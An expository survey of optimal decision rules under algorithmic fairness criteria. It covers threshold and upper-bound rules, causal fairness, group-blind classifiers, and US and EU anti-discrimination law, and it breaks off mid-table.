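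The danger of upper-bound rules depends on the decision maker being less strict than the people it decides about would want. In the German loan example, applicants break even at 0.31 and the bank at 0.91. This bank would lower a group's benefit by raising its threshold, and would adopt an upper-bound rule only if the group had to end up worse off than if everyone in it were refused. The danger is more realistic where the decision maker profits from accepting people who lose by it, as a clinic paid per treatment might.

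### A PPV target below the break-even probability

Wilms and Heitz also claim the theorem for benefits averaged over accepted people only, which includes the PPV, but the theorem has an exception in this case. Suppose a bank gains 4 from a repaid loan and loses 6 on a default, so t is 0.6. A group's success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the bank must lend to that group at a PPV of 0.4. The bank then loses 2 per loan on average.

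The upper-bound rule that meets the target accepts everyone below 0.8, which with 100 applicants means 80 loans and a loss of 160. Accepting only people between 0.39 and 0.41 also gives a PPV of 0.4, but results in 2 loans and a loss of 4. A narrower band would lose even less, so the best rule accepts as few people as possible. Those people can be in the middle of the distribution, with applicants on both sides refused.

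Baumann, Heitz and colleagues had already noted this in 2022. The later proof shows that, when the target is below t, a swap can raise utility as long as the bank accepts people on both sides of the target. It concludes that the bank should accept people on one side only, in threshold order. But if the target is 0.4, people on one side of it cannot average 0.4, so the only rules left are those that accept only people exactly at the target.

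A bank that can choose the common PPV avoids this by choosing a profitable level, provided both groups have members above t. It cannot avoid this if one group has nobody above t and the criterion still requires the bank to accept someone from that group.

### When the two break-even probabilities coincide

In the cancer drug example, patients and hospital both break even at 0.5. Withholding the drug from a patient at 0.7 lowers the patient's benefit by as much as giving it to one at 0.3, and both lower the hospital's utility by the same amount. Every way to reduce a group's benefit by a given amount therefore lowers the hospital's utility equally. Some threshold rule is still among the best, but so are many non-threshold rules, so Wilms and Heitz's claim that every rule on the frontier is a threshold rule does not hold.

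This matters for accuracy parity, which requires decisions to be correct equally often in each group. Accepting someone is correct with probability p and refusing them with probability 1 − p, so h(p) is 2p − 1, which is zero at p = 0.5. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* derives the best rules for parity in accuracy, acceptance rates, TPRs and FPRs, and states that each reduces to a constant threshold per group.

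Under accuracy parity, the paper's formula does not always determine the decisions. When both kinds of error carry the same weight, t is also 0.5. Decisions for the better-predicted group then have to become less accurate, and each lost point of accuracy reduces utility by the same amount, whichever decisions change. At the multiplier that achieves parity, the formula equals zero for every member of that group, so it leaves all their decisions arbitrary. The paper's experiments use these equal weights. With unequal weights, the line can slope downward and produce an upper-bound rule.

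### Two criteria at once

With two criteria the sum is still a straight line, but two prices can make it zero everywhere, as they did under equalized odds. The same can happen with any two different error-rate, predictive-value or acceptance-rate targets from the table. Two such targets normally fix both the share of the group that the bank accepts and the average success probability of those accepted, and the bank's gain depends only on these two quantities.

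Suppose a group has 100 members spread evenly from 0 to 1. The bank must accept half of them, with a PPV of 65 percent. A threshold at 0.5 would give 75 percent, which is too high. These rules all work:

| Rule | Accepted | Repay | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 80% of people above 0.5 and 20% of people below it | 50 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| Accept everyone between 0.4 and 0.9 | 50 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
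| Accept everyone above 0.6 or below 0.1 | 50 | 32.5 | 17.5 |

These rules have the same profit, TPR, FPR, PPV and FOR, but an applicant at 0.95 always gets a loan under the last rule and is always refused under the one that accepts a middle band. As Baumann and colleagues say of sufficiency, the rule for a group that cannot keep its threshold can take many forms. Benger and Ligett's mixture is one of them.

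Jiang and Dobriban choose among such rules by adding a further goal of changing as few of the original model's decisions as possible. They allow small gaps on several criteria at once. Their method picks a TPR and an FPR for each group within the region that mixtures of thresholds can reach. For each central value of the PPV, a linear program finds the best pairs of rates, and a grid search then compares the central values. On COMPAS and a census income dataset, the method satisfied approximate versions of statistical parity, equalized odds and PPV parity together, and accuracy fell by nearly the smallest amount possible.

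The method mixes only lower-bound thresholds, so it can never bring a group's PPV below the group's base rate, and it excludes the upper-bound rules that are sometimes best under PPV parity. The paper cites an earlier result that lower-bound thresholds are optimal for every criterion in this family, which conflicts with the 2022 proof about PPV parity that Dobriban coauthored. The restriction may appeal to someone who finds upper-bound rules unacceptable, but it can reduce the decision maker's utility.

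*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) satisfies two conflicting criteria by changing people's behavior as well as the decision rule. It first equalizes error rates by randomizing, as Hardt and colleagues did. It then adjusts the stakes of the decision so that people behave differently and base rates become equal, which makes predictive values equal too. The threshold calculation does not apply here, because it treats the distribution of success probabilities as fixed.

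### Benefits that differ between people with the same success probability

Wilms and Heitz give everyone in a group the same benefit matrix, but a loan may matter far more to an applicant whom every other bank has refused. The distributive justice framework of Baumann and colleagues allows benefits to differ for each individual, partly because, as the economist Amartya Sen argued, the same resources do not give everyone the same opportunities.

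Let B(x) be the expected benefit of a loan to someone with file x. The bank then accepts the person if

p − t + λ × B(x) > 0, that is, if p > t − λ × B(x).

Each applicant's threshold now depends on how much they would gain from the loan. With t = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, an applicant who would gain 1 needs a success probability above 0.7, and one who would gain 0.2 needs more than 0.78. The bank would therefore lend to the first applicant at a success probability of 0.72 but refuse the second at 0.77. The earlier proof that the best rule needs only success probability and group does not apply here, because it covers only criteria that depend on group, decision and outcome.

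If the bank has to use only p, it can replace B(x) with its average over people with the same p. That average can vary with p in any way, so the sum can cross zero several times and the best rule can consist of several separate bands of p.

### Welfare that is curved in p

With a fixed benefit matrix, expected benefit is a straight line in p. The priority patterns above keep this property because they weight the average benefits of whole groups. If a decision maker instead gives priority to worse-off individuals within a group, the line becomes a curve.

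Suppose a public lender has too few loans for everyone, and applicants break even at p = 0.2. The lender multiplies each applicant's expected gain, p − 0.2, by 1 − p, so that people with poorer prospects count for more.

| Success probability | Expected gain | Weight | Value of a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
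| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

If the money runs out at a value of 0.12, the lender accepts everyone between 0.4 and 0.8. People below the band gain little from a loan, and people above it have little priority. The lender can arrive at this rule without comparing groups. The same pattern can arise when a program makes the most difference to people with middling prospects, because the strongest would succeed anyway and the weakest would fail even with the program.

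### Causal criteria

All the criteria so far compare groups on decisions and outcomes. Causal criteria are based on what would have happened if something had been different. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) divides them into those that consider a different decision and those that consider a different group membership.

Their running example is a college that sees applicants' race and test scores. Y(1) is whether an applicant would graduate if admitted, and Y(0) is whether they would graduate from another college if rejected. Counterfactual predictive parity requires that, among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted be the same in each group. This is FOR parity with Y(1) as the outcome, so the calculation above again gives a threshold for each group. Counterfactual equalized odds replaces Y with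 Y(1) in ordinary equalized odds, and it too can leave a group's rule undetermined.

Principal fairness compares applicants who are alike in both Y(1) and Y(0), their outcomes if admitted and if rejected. Two people with a 70 percent chance of graduating if admitted may have different chances of graduating elsewhere if rejected. They then count differently toward the criterion, so a threshold on the success probability alone is no longer enough.

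Counterfactual fairness has the most drastic effect. It requires that an applicant's chance of admission would be the same if their race had been different, including any effect of race on schooling and test scores. If a different race could have led to any test score, the college can only hold a lottery in which all applicants have the same chance. To see why, suppose the highest admission probability of any applicant is 60 percent. It must equal the average probability for the people this applicant might have been in the other group. No probability in that average exceeds 60 percent, so all of them must be exactly 60 percent. Since this applicant could have had any test score, this covers everyone in the other group. The same argument in reverse covers everyone in the first group.

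The result is similar for path-specific fairness, which blocks only chosen effects of race, such as its effect on test scores through educational opportunities. If the college also considers age, and race has no effect on age, it may admit people by age but still not by test score. The college can still use thresholds in the special case where a change of race would shift every score by the same number of points, with cut-offs that differ by that number. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such a uniform effect is unlikely. Versions of the criterion that compare broader sets of applicants can also avoid the lottery.

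They then simulated 100,000 applicants, in a population where one group had fewer educational opportunities on average. Among the policies satisfying each causal criterion, they found the one that scored best on a measure combining graduation and diversity. In every case, another policy with the same number of places produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. They also proved that such a better policy exists for almost every population under counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness and path-specific fairness.

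Counterfactual predictive parity can be efficient, but often isn't. If the disadvantaged group has a lower average graduation rate and the groups' distributions have similar shapes, then under a single threshold, a smaller share of that group's rejected applicants would have graduated. To equalize the shares, the college has to be stricter with that group, which reduces both diversity and graduation.

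If policies are judged by their consequences, these results are strong evidence against imposing the criteria exactly. They do not refute the view that it is wrong in itself for race to affect a decision through unequal schooling. The theorem ranks policies only by the preferences of people who care about graduation and diversity, and it has little bearing on approximate versions of the criteria. Nilforoshan and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic problem, which is that it is hard to say what changing a person's race means.

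*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) considers a requirement that both the treatment and its expected outcome be the same for a person and their counterfactual counterpart. At most one policy can meet this requirement, so the decision maker has no range of rules from which to choose the best. Suppose treatment would give the person an outcome of 8 and the counterpart 6, while no treatment would give them 3 and 4. Their expected outcomes are equal only if both are treated with probability one third, which gives each 14/3. If the person did better than the counterpart both with and without treatment, no probability would work.

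Even when a best rule exists, the data may not be enough to identify it. Huh, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness*, study an algorithm that learns from the results of its own decisions. The algorithm observes what happened to each person but not what would have happened to their counterpart, so two situations can produce identical data but have different best fair actions. Unless the data are rich enough to distinguish such situations, the algorithm's combined loss from missed reward and unfairness grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

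## Whether the rule may depend on group membership

Almost all the optimal rules described so far set a separate threshold for each group, so the decision maker has to know each person's group and act on it. The law often forbids this, and some people object to it even where it is legal. Others think separate thresholds are the most transparent way to reach a fairness goal, because a rule that doesn't use group membership has to rely on other information that predicts it.

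### Unequal treatment or an open policy

The objection to using group membership is the equal-treatment argument for a single threshold. If the rule cannot use sex, a man and a woman with otherwise identical files at least get the same decision.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, defend separate thresholds against the common compromise of using group membership to train a model but not as an input to the finished model. They argue that developers who do this are pursuing the same shift in acceptance rates by less visible means. Policymakers can debate whether the difference between two thresholds is too large, but the settings of a constrained training procedure are much harder to interpret.

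They do not think separate thresholds are always justified. They note that Asian students in the United States are both over-represented in higher education and discriminated against, so acceptance rates alone cannot determine which group should get the lower threshold.

### The best rule when the group is hidden

Suppose the bank's past data include each person's group, but its rule may use only the applicant's file. The success probability p is now the probability of repayment given the file alone. Let r be the probability that the applicant belongs to group 1, given the file. As before, q₀ and q₁ are the groups' shares of all applicants.

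Under statistical parity, accepting this person raises group 1's acceptance rate in proportion to r/q₁ and group 0's in proportion to (1 − r)/q₀. The gap between the groups therefore changes in proportion to

r/q₁ − (1 − r)/q₀ = (r − q₁) / (q₀ × q₁).

With a price λ on the gap, the bank accepts the applicant if

p > t + λ × (r − q₁) / (q₀ × q₁).

Zeng and colleagues derive this rule from the same lemma as their separate thresholds. If the file contains no information about the applicant's group, r equals q₁ and the threshold is the bank's usual t. If the group can be determined with certainty from the file, r is 1 or 0 and the formula gives the separate thresholds. With two equally large groups, t = 0.5 and λ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.6 for an applicant known to be in group 1, 0.4 for one known to be in group 0, and 0.56 for one who is in group 1 with probability 0.8.

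Under equal opportunity only repayers count. Let s be the probability that the applicant belongs to group 1, given the file and given that they would repay. Let ρ be group 1's share of all repayers, and π the overall base rate. For moderate values of λ, the threshold is

t / (1 − λ × (s − ρ) / (π × ρ × (1 − ρ))).

*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) describes this as inferring the group and adjusting the threshold according to the confidence of that inference. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* shows that with several sensitive features, the adjustment becomes a weighted sum of membership probabilities. When there are more than two options, Zhang and colleagues use the same probabilities to adjust each option's score.

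All these rules need group labels in the training data to estimate r. American lenders often lack these labels because federal rules generally bar them from asking about race except for home loans. Many lenders estimate race from surnames and addresses when they test their models for disparities.

### What hiding the group costs

Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any given acceptance rates in two groups, a rule without access to group membership is never more accurate than separate thresholds, and is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions. Separate thresholds accept the strongest members of each group, while a rule without access to group membership will usually accept some weaker ones instead. The theorem covers limits on the difference or ratio of acceptance rates. Under other criteria, hiding group membership cannot help either, since a decision-maker who knows it can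 always ignore it.

They illustrate the problem with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged about 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had not affected hiring. They trained a classifier with a fairness constraint designed by Zafar and colleagues, without giving it data on sex. The classifier nearly equalized hiring rates between men and women by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old practice would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the old practice would have rejected.

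A smaller example shows how the employer's loss from equalizing hiring rates depends on how well a clue predicts an applicant's sex. The employer gains 1 from a good hire and loses 1 from a bad one, so it breaks even on an applicant with a 0.5 probability of success. Among 100 men, 60 have a success probability of 0.7 and 40 have 0.4; among 100 women, 30 have 0.7 and 70 have 0.4. With no constraint, the employer hires 60 men and 30 women and gains 36 in expectation. The table gives the way to equalize hiring rates that reduces this gain least, both when the employer knows each applicant's sex and when it knows only their hair length, which has no effect on success.

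| | Sex known | Sex hidden, long hair on 80% of women and 20% of men | Sex hidden, long hair on 60% of women and 40% of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired with 0.4 | 30 | 35 | 42 |
| Men hired with 0.4 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| Women refused with 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Men refused with 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Hiring rate for both | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Price λ | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.2 |
| Employer's gain | 30 | 28 | 21.2 |

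When hair length is a poor clue to gender, hiring every long-haired applicant still leaves a gap of four percentage points. The employer has to close it by refusing eight strong applicants with short hair, two of them women. The threshold is then 0.70 for strong applicants with short hair, 75 percent of whom are men, and 0.32 for weak applicants with long hair, 28 percent of whom are men. The employer refuses two women with a success probability of 0.7 while hiring 42 women with a probability of 0.4 because of hair length, which has nothing to do with the job. With separate thresholds for men and women, the employer would always hire the stronger women first. It could also avoid rejecting any woman it would have hired without the constraint.

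Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers simulated past discrimination by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. A model trained on these data admitted women at 71.4 percent of the rate for men. Adding the constraint raised this to 77.6 percent, the method's maximum. Of the 43 applicants who lost a place because of the constraint, five were women whose files resembled those of men. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3 percent with the same accuracy, and about 100 percent with a further loss of accuracy of less than 1 percent.

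Part of this shortfall comes from the method, which replaces the gap in acceptance rates with a quantity that is easier to optimize. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which training with such substitutes leads to the best rule, with or without access to group membership. A better method could therefore come closer to the best group-hidden rule, but Lipton and colleagues' theorem would still limit it.

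In real data, the clues to a person's group are often choices the person made. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) notes that a method of this kind can equalize admission rates by favoring fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. A woman who applies to study machine learning is then at a disadvantage, which may strengthen the pattern the method was supposed to correct. Lipton and colleagues add that developers have an incentive to collect features that reveal the group, even if those features are unrelated to the outcome.

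### The Adult income comparison

The Pareto theorem in *Fairness vs Performance* assumes that the decision maker can set each group's rule independently. Wilms and Heitz point out that this may be roughly possible without the group label if the other features are informative enough. Their evidence is a comparison on the Adult income data, where accepting someone means predicting that they have a high income. They measured performance by accuracy and unfairness by the gap in acceptance rates between men and women.

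They trained a logistic regression without sex on 5,000 cases and then tried 100 × 100 pairs of thresholds, one for each sex, on the other 40,222. They compared the best pairs with an algorithm by Liu and Vicente that trains a classifier to reduce both errors and the gap. Sex is not an input to this classifier, and training uses it only to measure the gap.

The separate thresholds gave clearly better combinations of accuracy and fairness. To see why, Wilms and Heitz sorted people into 25 bins by their estimated success probability and calculated the share accepted in each bin. At the highest accuracy, both methods applied a cut-off of about 0.5 to both sexes, so knowing sex gave no advantage. The classifier still did worse because acceptance rose gradually around its cut-off instead of jumping. When the permitted gap was five percentage points, the classifier in effect used a lower cut-off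 for women and a higher one for men, although sex was not one of its inputs.

One such comparison shows that removing sex from the inputs does not rule out different thresholds for men and women, but it cannot show how often this happens or how close the match usually is. Wilms and Heitz call it anecdotal and leave the general claim to further research. Sex is also unusually easy to infer from the Adult data, which record whether a person is a husband or a wife. In the admissions data, a model that guessed applicants' sex had an AUC of only 0.59, so a method has far less information about sex to use.

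The choice of method also affects how close the groups' acceptance rates are. Lipton and colleagues tested Zafar's constraint on the Adult data and found that women's acceptance rate was 29 percent of men's with the constraint and 31 percent without any constraint. Using separate thresholds for men and women raised this to 53 percent with the same accuracy.

The blurred cut-off means people of the same sex with the same estimated probability got different decisions. Some of this must come from ordinary differences between the two models, since the blur also appears at the highest accuracy. The comparison does not show how much comes from favoring people who look like members of one sex.

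### American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, including decisions based openly on race or sex and the deliberate use of proxies. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice with no legitimate justification disproportionately affects one group. A company that uses separate thresholds for different groups risks a claim of disparate treatment, while one with a single threshold may face a claim of disparate impact if it accepts far fewer members of one group.

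The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to public employment offices that reported each applicant's percentile within their own racial group. Applying one cut-off to these percentiles selects the same share of each group, so for a given test, the practice amounted to the best rule under statistical parity.

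The same act added disparate impact to Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination. The Supreme Court had recognized it under that law since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Employers therefore have a reason to narrow gaps but may not use the most efficient method. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. The Court held that fear of a disparate-impact suit did not justify discarding the results without strong evidence that the city would lose such a suit.

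Lipton and colleagues observe that hiding the group from a model fits the *Ricci* ruling well, because the employer designs the test before anyone takes it. But they doubt that this should be enough to make the model legal. If the group can be inferred exactly from the other features, the model can reproduce any rule that uses the group directly, and they think it should face equal legal suspicion.

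In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its 1976 amendments forbid discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction. The act's regulation had recognized disparate impact since 1977, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from it in April 2026 (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*). The CFPB argues that the act lacks the language about effects found in other discrimination laws, and that the old rule relied only on legislative history. However, a 1976 Senate report in that history explicitly states that courts and agencies may look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it names *Griggs* as a guide.

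The rule also closed the main legal route for lenders to set a lower threshold for one group. For-profit lenders could previously run special purpose credit programs for people who would probably not get a loan under the usual standards, and could limit a program to one group. According to the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, they may no longer limit programs by race, color, national origin or sex. In August 2026, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programs (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

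These changes follow an April 2025 executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff in September 2025 to close cases that rested only on disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing such claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

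Agencies cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers over disparate impact. Mortgage applicants can sue under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 covers disparate impact. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does too. The CFPB's rule was set to take effect on July 21, 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

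Two civil rights and community development organizations sued to overturn the rule on October 29, 2026, their lawyers announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Lenders still may not set thresholds by race, and federal agencies now put much less pressure on them to narrow racial gaps in other ways.

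### European law

Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination arises when a neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

EU law allows only narrow exceptions to its ban on direct discrimination. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers use statistics to charge men and women different premiums. Employers may take positive action for an underrepresented sex, but in *Abrahamsson* (2000) the Court rejected a Swedish rule that preferred candidates of that sex over better-qualified candidates of the other. A lower threshold for women would have much the same effect as the Swedish rule.

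A rule that does not use group membership may also be unlawful. In 2015, the Court considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed its meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district. It held that this could be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to ethnic origin, even though the practice affected everyone in the district. A model trained to favor people who resemble members of one group might raise the same issue. Wilms and Heitz ask what remains of the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination if methods without access to group membership still produce group-specific thresholds.

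Developers also need permission to use the data. The EU's data protection law prohibits processing information about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, with some exceptions. Sex is not on that list. The AI Act adds an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools. They may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems. The exception suits a developer who uses group membership in training but not in the finished rule, but it does not make separate thresholds lawful.

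### Less discriminatory alternatives

In a disparate-impact employment case, the plaintiff has to show that a practice disadvantages a group. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it. EU law requires that a criterion be necessary, which raises a similar question about whether a less disparate alternative would serve the same purpose.

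Wilms and Heitz propose the Pareto frontier as a benchmark for this search. An expert can draw the frontier and measure how far a company's rule is from it. Earlier methods searched only within one type of model, so a failure to find a better rule could mean that the search was too narrow.

The benchmark is more useful to the defense than to the plaintiff. A company whose rule is on the frontier can argue that no other rule based on the same information would reduce the disparity without reducing its utility. A plaintiff can show that a rule below the frontier could be improved, but the better rule may need separate thresholds that the law forbids. In the hiring example, an employer that knows each applicant's sex can gain 30 with equal hiring rates. An employer that sees only the weaker clue can gain at most 21.2, and the difference of 8.8 is not evidence that it overlooked a lawful alternative.

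A fairer benchmark for such an employer would be the frontier for rules that cannot use group membership. To calculate it, an expert has to know how the probability of success and the probability of group membership vary together, which is harder to estimate than the separate distributions needed for the ordinary frontier.

Both frontiers also depend on what information is available. A lender that starts to consider rent payments may identify good borrowers whom its old data missed, and reach a combination of profit and fairness beyond its previous frontier. Even a lender on its frontier may therefore have a less discriminatory alternative, if it can collect better data at a reasonable cost. When every alternative reduces the company's profit, a court still has to decide how large a loss the company must accept.

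## Whether a stronger candidate may lose to a weaker one in the same group

Some of the best rules refuse an applicant while accepting a weaker one from the same group. The usual reasons for separate thresholds cannot justify this. A bank may set a lower threshold for a group whose members faced discrimination or had worse schools, but those disadvantages are no reason to prefer the weaker of two applicants from that group. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* calls accepting stronger applicants before weaker ones a minimal requirement for fairness within a group. The rules that violate this requirement do so in different ways, some easier to defend than others.

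### Graded lotteries, skipping rules and upper-bound thresholds

In a graded lottery, the chance of acceptance never falls as the success probability rises, so a stronger applicant can lose to a weaker one only through bad luck. A skipping rule involves no randomness and refuses every applicant in one range of success probabilities while accepting weaker applicants in a lower range. An upper-bound threshold always refuses the strongest applicants.

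| Requirement | Best rule within a group |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity, equal TPR or equal FPR | Keeps the order |
| Equalized odds | Keeps the order if the ROC curves cross at the best point; otherwise a graded lottery is enough |
| Sufficiency | Usually breaks the order in all groups but one; a graded lottery is enough |
| PPV parity or FOR parity | Keeps the order or uses an upper-bound threshold |
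| Equal average benefit | Keeps the order or uses an upper-bound threshold |
| Counterfactual fairness | Gives everyone the same chance, if a different race could have led to any test score |

Equalized odds requires only a graded lottery, because Hardt and colleagues' rule mixes two lower-bound thresholds. For sufficiency, Benger and Ligett mix a lower-bound threshold with a plain lottery, which also produces a graded lottery. In their example, this mixture gives group 1 applicants with a success probability of 0.85 an 84 percent chance of a loan and everyone else in the group a 5 percent chance. If the bank draws separately for each person, then among pairs of applicants with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.85, it accepts the weaker and refuses the stronger less than 1 percent of the time.

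A graded lottery cannot replace an upper-bound threshold. If the bank accepts a share μ of a group with base rate π, then

PPV − π = Cov(d(p), p) / μ,

where Cov is the covariance between the chance of acceptance and the success probability. It is never negative in a graded lottery and always negative under an upper-bound threshold. When Baumann and colleagues' simulated bank refused the best applicants of a small group, the group's PPV was 0.56 and its base rate 0.60.

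If a bank randomly draws one cut-off for the whole group each month, it can run a graded lottery without passing over anyone for a weaker applicant that month. The groups' statistics then match only on average over many months. In Benger and Ligett's example, the bank would lend to everyone in group 1 in 5 percent of months, to only the 400 strongest in 79 percent, and to nobody in 16 percent.

### Cherry-picking and cake-cutting

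In *Cherry on the Cake*, Favier and Calders (2024) study rules that pick unsuitable members of a group to satisfy a fairness criterion, a practice known in the literature as cherry-picking. Their definition covers graded lotteries, skipping rules and upper-bound thresholds.

The method comes from fair cake-cutting, the mathematics of dividing something among people who value its parts differently. Here the applicants are the cake, and the bank divides them between acceptance and refusal. An applicant with success probability p counts as p if accepted and 1 − p if refused, which is the probability that the decision is correct. Suppose half of a group has a success probability of 0.9 and half has 0.3. If the bank accepts only the stronger half, 45 percent of all cases are correct acceptances and 35 percent are correct refusals. If it accepts half of the group by lottery, those shares fall to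 30 and 20 percent.

The pairs of numbers that decision rules can produce for a group form a convex region, which is the group's ROC region mirrored and rescaled. A 1985 theorem by Weller implies that threshold rules make up the outer edge of this region, where neither number can rise unless the other falls. Favier and Calders show that, as long as nobody's outcome is certain, a rule preserves the order of candidates within the group exactly when it lies on that edge.

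Favier and Calders then ask which criteria can make the best rule lie inside the region instead of on its edge. Under equal TPR, a bank whose rule is inside the region can add correct refusals while keeping correct acceptances fixed. Under statistical parity, it can add equal amounts of both without changing its acceptance rate. Either way, its decisions improve and still meet the criterion, so some best rule accepts stronger candidates before weaker ones in the same group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, and Menon and Williamson, had already shown this for expected utility. Favier and Calders extend it to any measure of performance that never falls when both kinds of correct decision increase.

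PPV and accuracy rise with both kinds of correct decision, so moving a group to the edge of its region can make its figure too good to match the other group's. Favier and Calders prove that, for almost any statistic of this type, there are two groups and a measure of performance for which every best rule cherry-picks. To prove this, they take a small group that the model predicts slightly worse than the majority, find a point inside its region that matches the majority's figure, and construct a measure of performance that is highest there. The theorem rules out a general guarantee against cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that a bank maximizing ordinary profit will cherry-pick.

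The main example is a university that must equalize the graduation rates of the men and women it admits, where the women currently graduate more often. Suppose two thirds of the admitted men graduate, as do 18 of the 20 admitted women. The university could lower the women's threshold and admit 28 more women who each have a 50 percent chance of graduating, for an expected 32 graduates out of 48. Or it could admit seven more women who are certain to drop out, for 18 graduates out of 27. Either option brings the women's rate to two thirds, but overworked staff may prefer seven extra students to 28.

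Admitting the seven dropouts instead saves 21 places but loses 14 graduates, so by expected utility it is worthwhile only if the university's break-even probability is above two thirds. In that case the average admitted student is a loss, and the university does best by admitting no women. Favier and Calders acknowledge this. The example shows how an institution could use a fairness criterion to disguise unfair admissions, but admitting the seven dropouts is the best choice only under an objective other than expected utility.

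They conclude that practitioners should "stop viewing fairness as something to optimize for". They recommend training a model to give calibrated scores and then setting a fairness policy openly, as a separate step. Otherwise, a model trained for fairness might give weaker candidates higher scores than stronger ones, and a threshold on those scores would look orderly while hiding the cherry-picking.

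This would make a strange rule easier to notice but would not prevent one. Hardt and colleagues' lotteries and Baumann and colleagues' upper-bound thresholds both come from applying a separate fairness step to accurate probabilities. *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* (2025) limits optimization to finding the Pareto-optimal rules. People then have to choose among these rules using other values, which could include within-group order.

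### Blaming the criterion or the objective

When the best rule under a criterion is perverse, one response is to reject the criterion. Suppose a bank refuses the best members of a small group to equalize PPVs across groups. If equal PPVs were enough for fairness, the bank would be treating everyone fairly, which few people would accept. This is a good argument that PPV parity is not sufficient for fairness, but it doesn't show that parity is unnecessary. A bank that refuses everybody satisfies equalized odds, and nobody takes that as a refutation of equalized odds.

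*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) distinguishes between enforcing a fairness criterion as a constraint and using it to look for problems. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A difference in error rates may reveal that a model serves one group badly, even if forcing the rates to be equal doesn't help that group. On this view, if the best rule under a criterion has perverse results, that is a reason against enforcing the criterion, but not against using it as a diagnostic.

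A decision maker may refuse strong applicants even if its objective is generous, although another response blames self-interest. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2023), in *Fair Machine Learning Through Post-processing*, warn that imposing PPV parity, FOR parity or sufficiency on utility-maximizing decision makers may have ethically problematic results. In Hertweck and colleagues' loan example, a loan benefits an applicant by 16 × (p − 0.31) on average, and the simulated bank gains 10 × (p − 0.3). These are almost proportional, so a lender that maximized its applicants' total benefit under PPV parity would refuse the same strong applicants as the bank.

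A stronger candidate can lose to a weaker one in the same group when a rule combines an equality requirement with an objective that sums everyone's gains, because many small gains in a large group can then outweigh a few large losses in a small one. Rambachan and colleagues' welfare weights avoid this problem because they have no equality requirement. Maximin avoids it when acceptance is worth more to a person who succeeds.

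### The cost of requiring within-group order

A supporter of PPV parity can instead call the criterion incomplete and add a second constraint, that no one is rejected in favor of a weaker candidate from the same group. The FairBayes-DPP algorithm in effect satisfies this constraint, since it uses only lower-bound thresholds. A lottery may still decide between people exactly at a cut-off. The table shows what is lost by adding the constraint in three earlier examples. The first two use populations from Baumann and colleagues and from Benger and Ligett.

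| Example | Without required order | With required order |
|---|---|---|
| PPV parity, group 1 a tenth the size of group 0 | Profit of 15.8 per 11 applicants | 15.2 |
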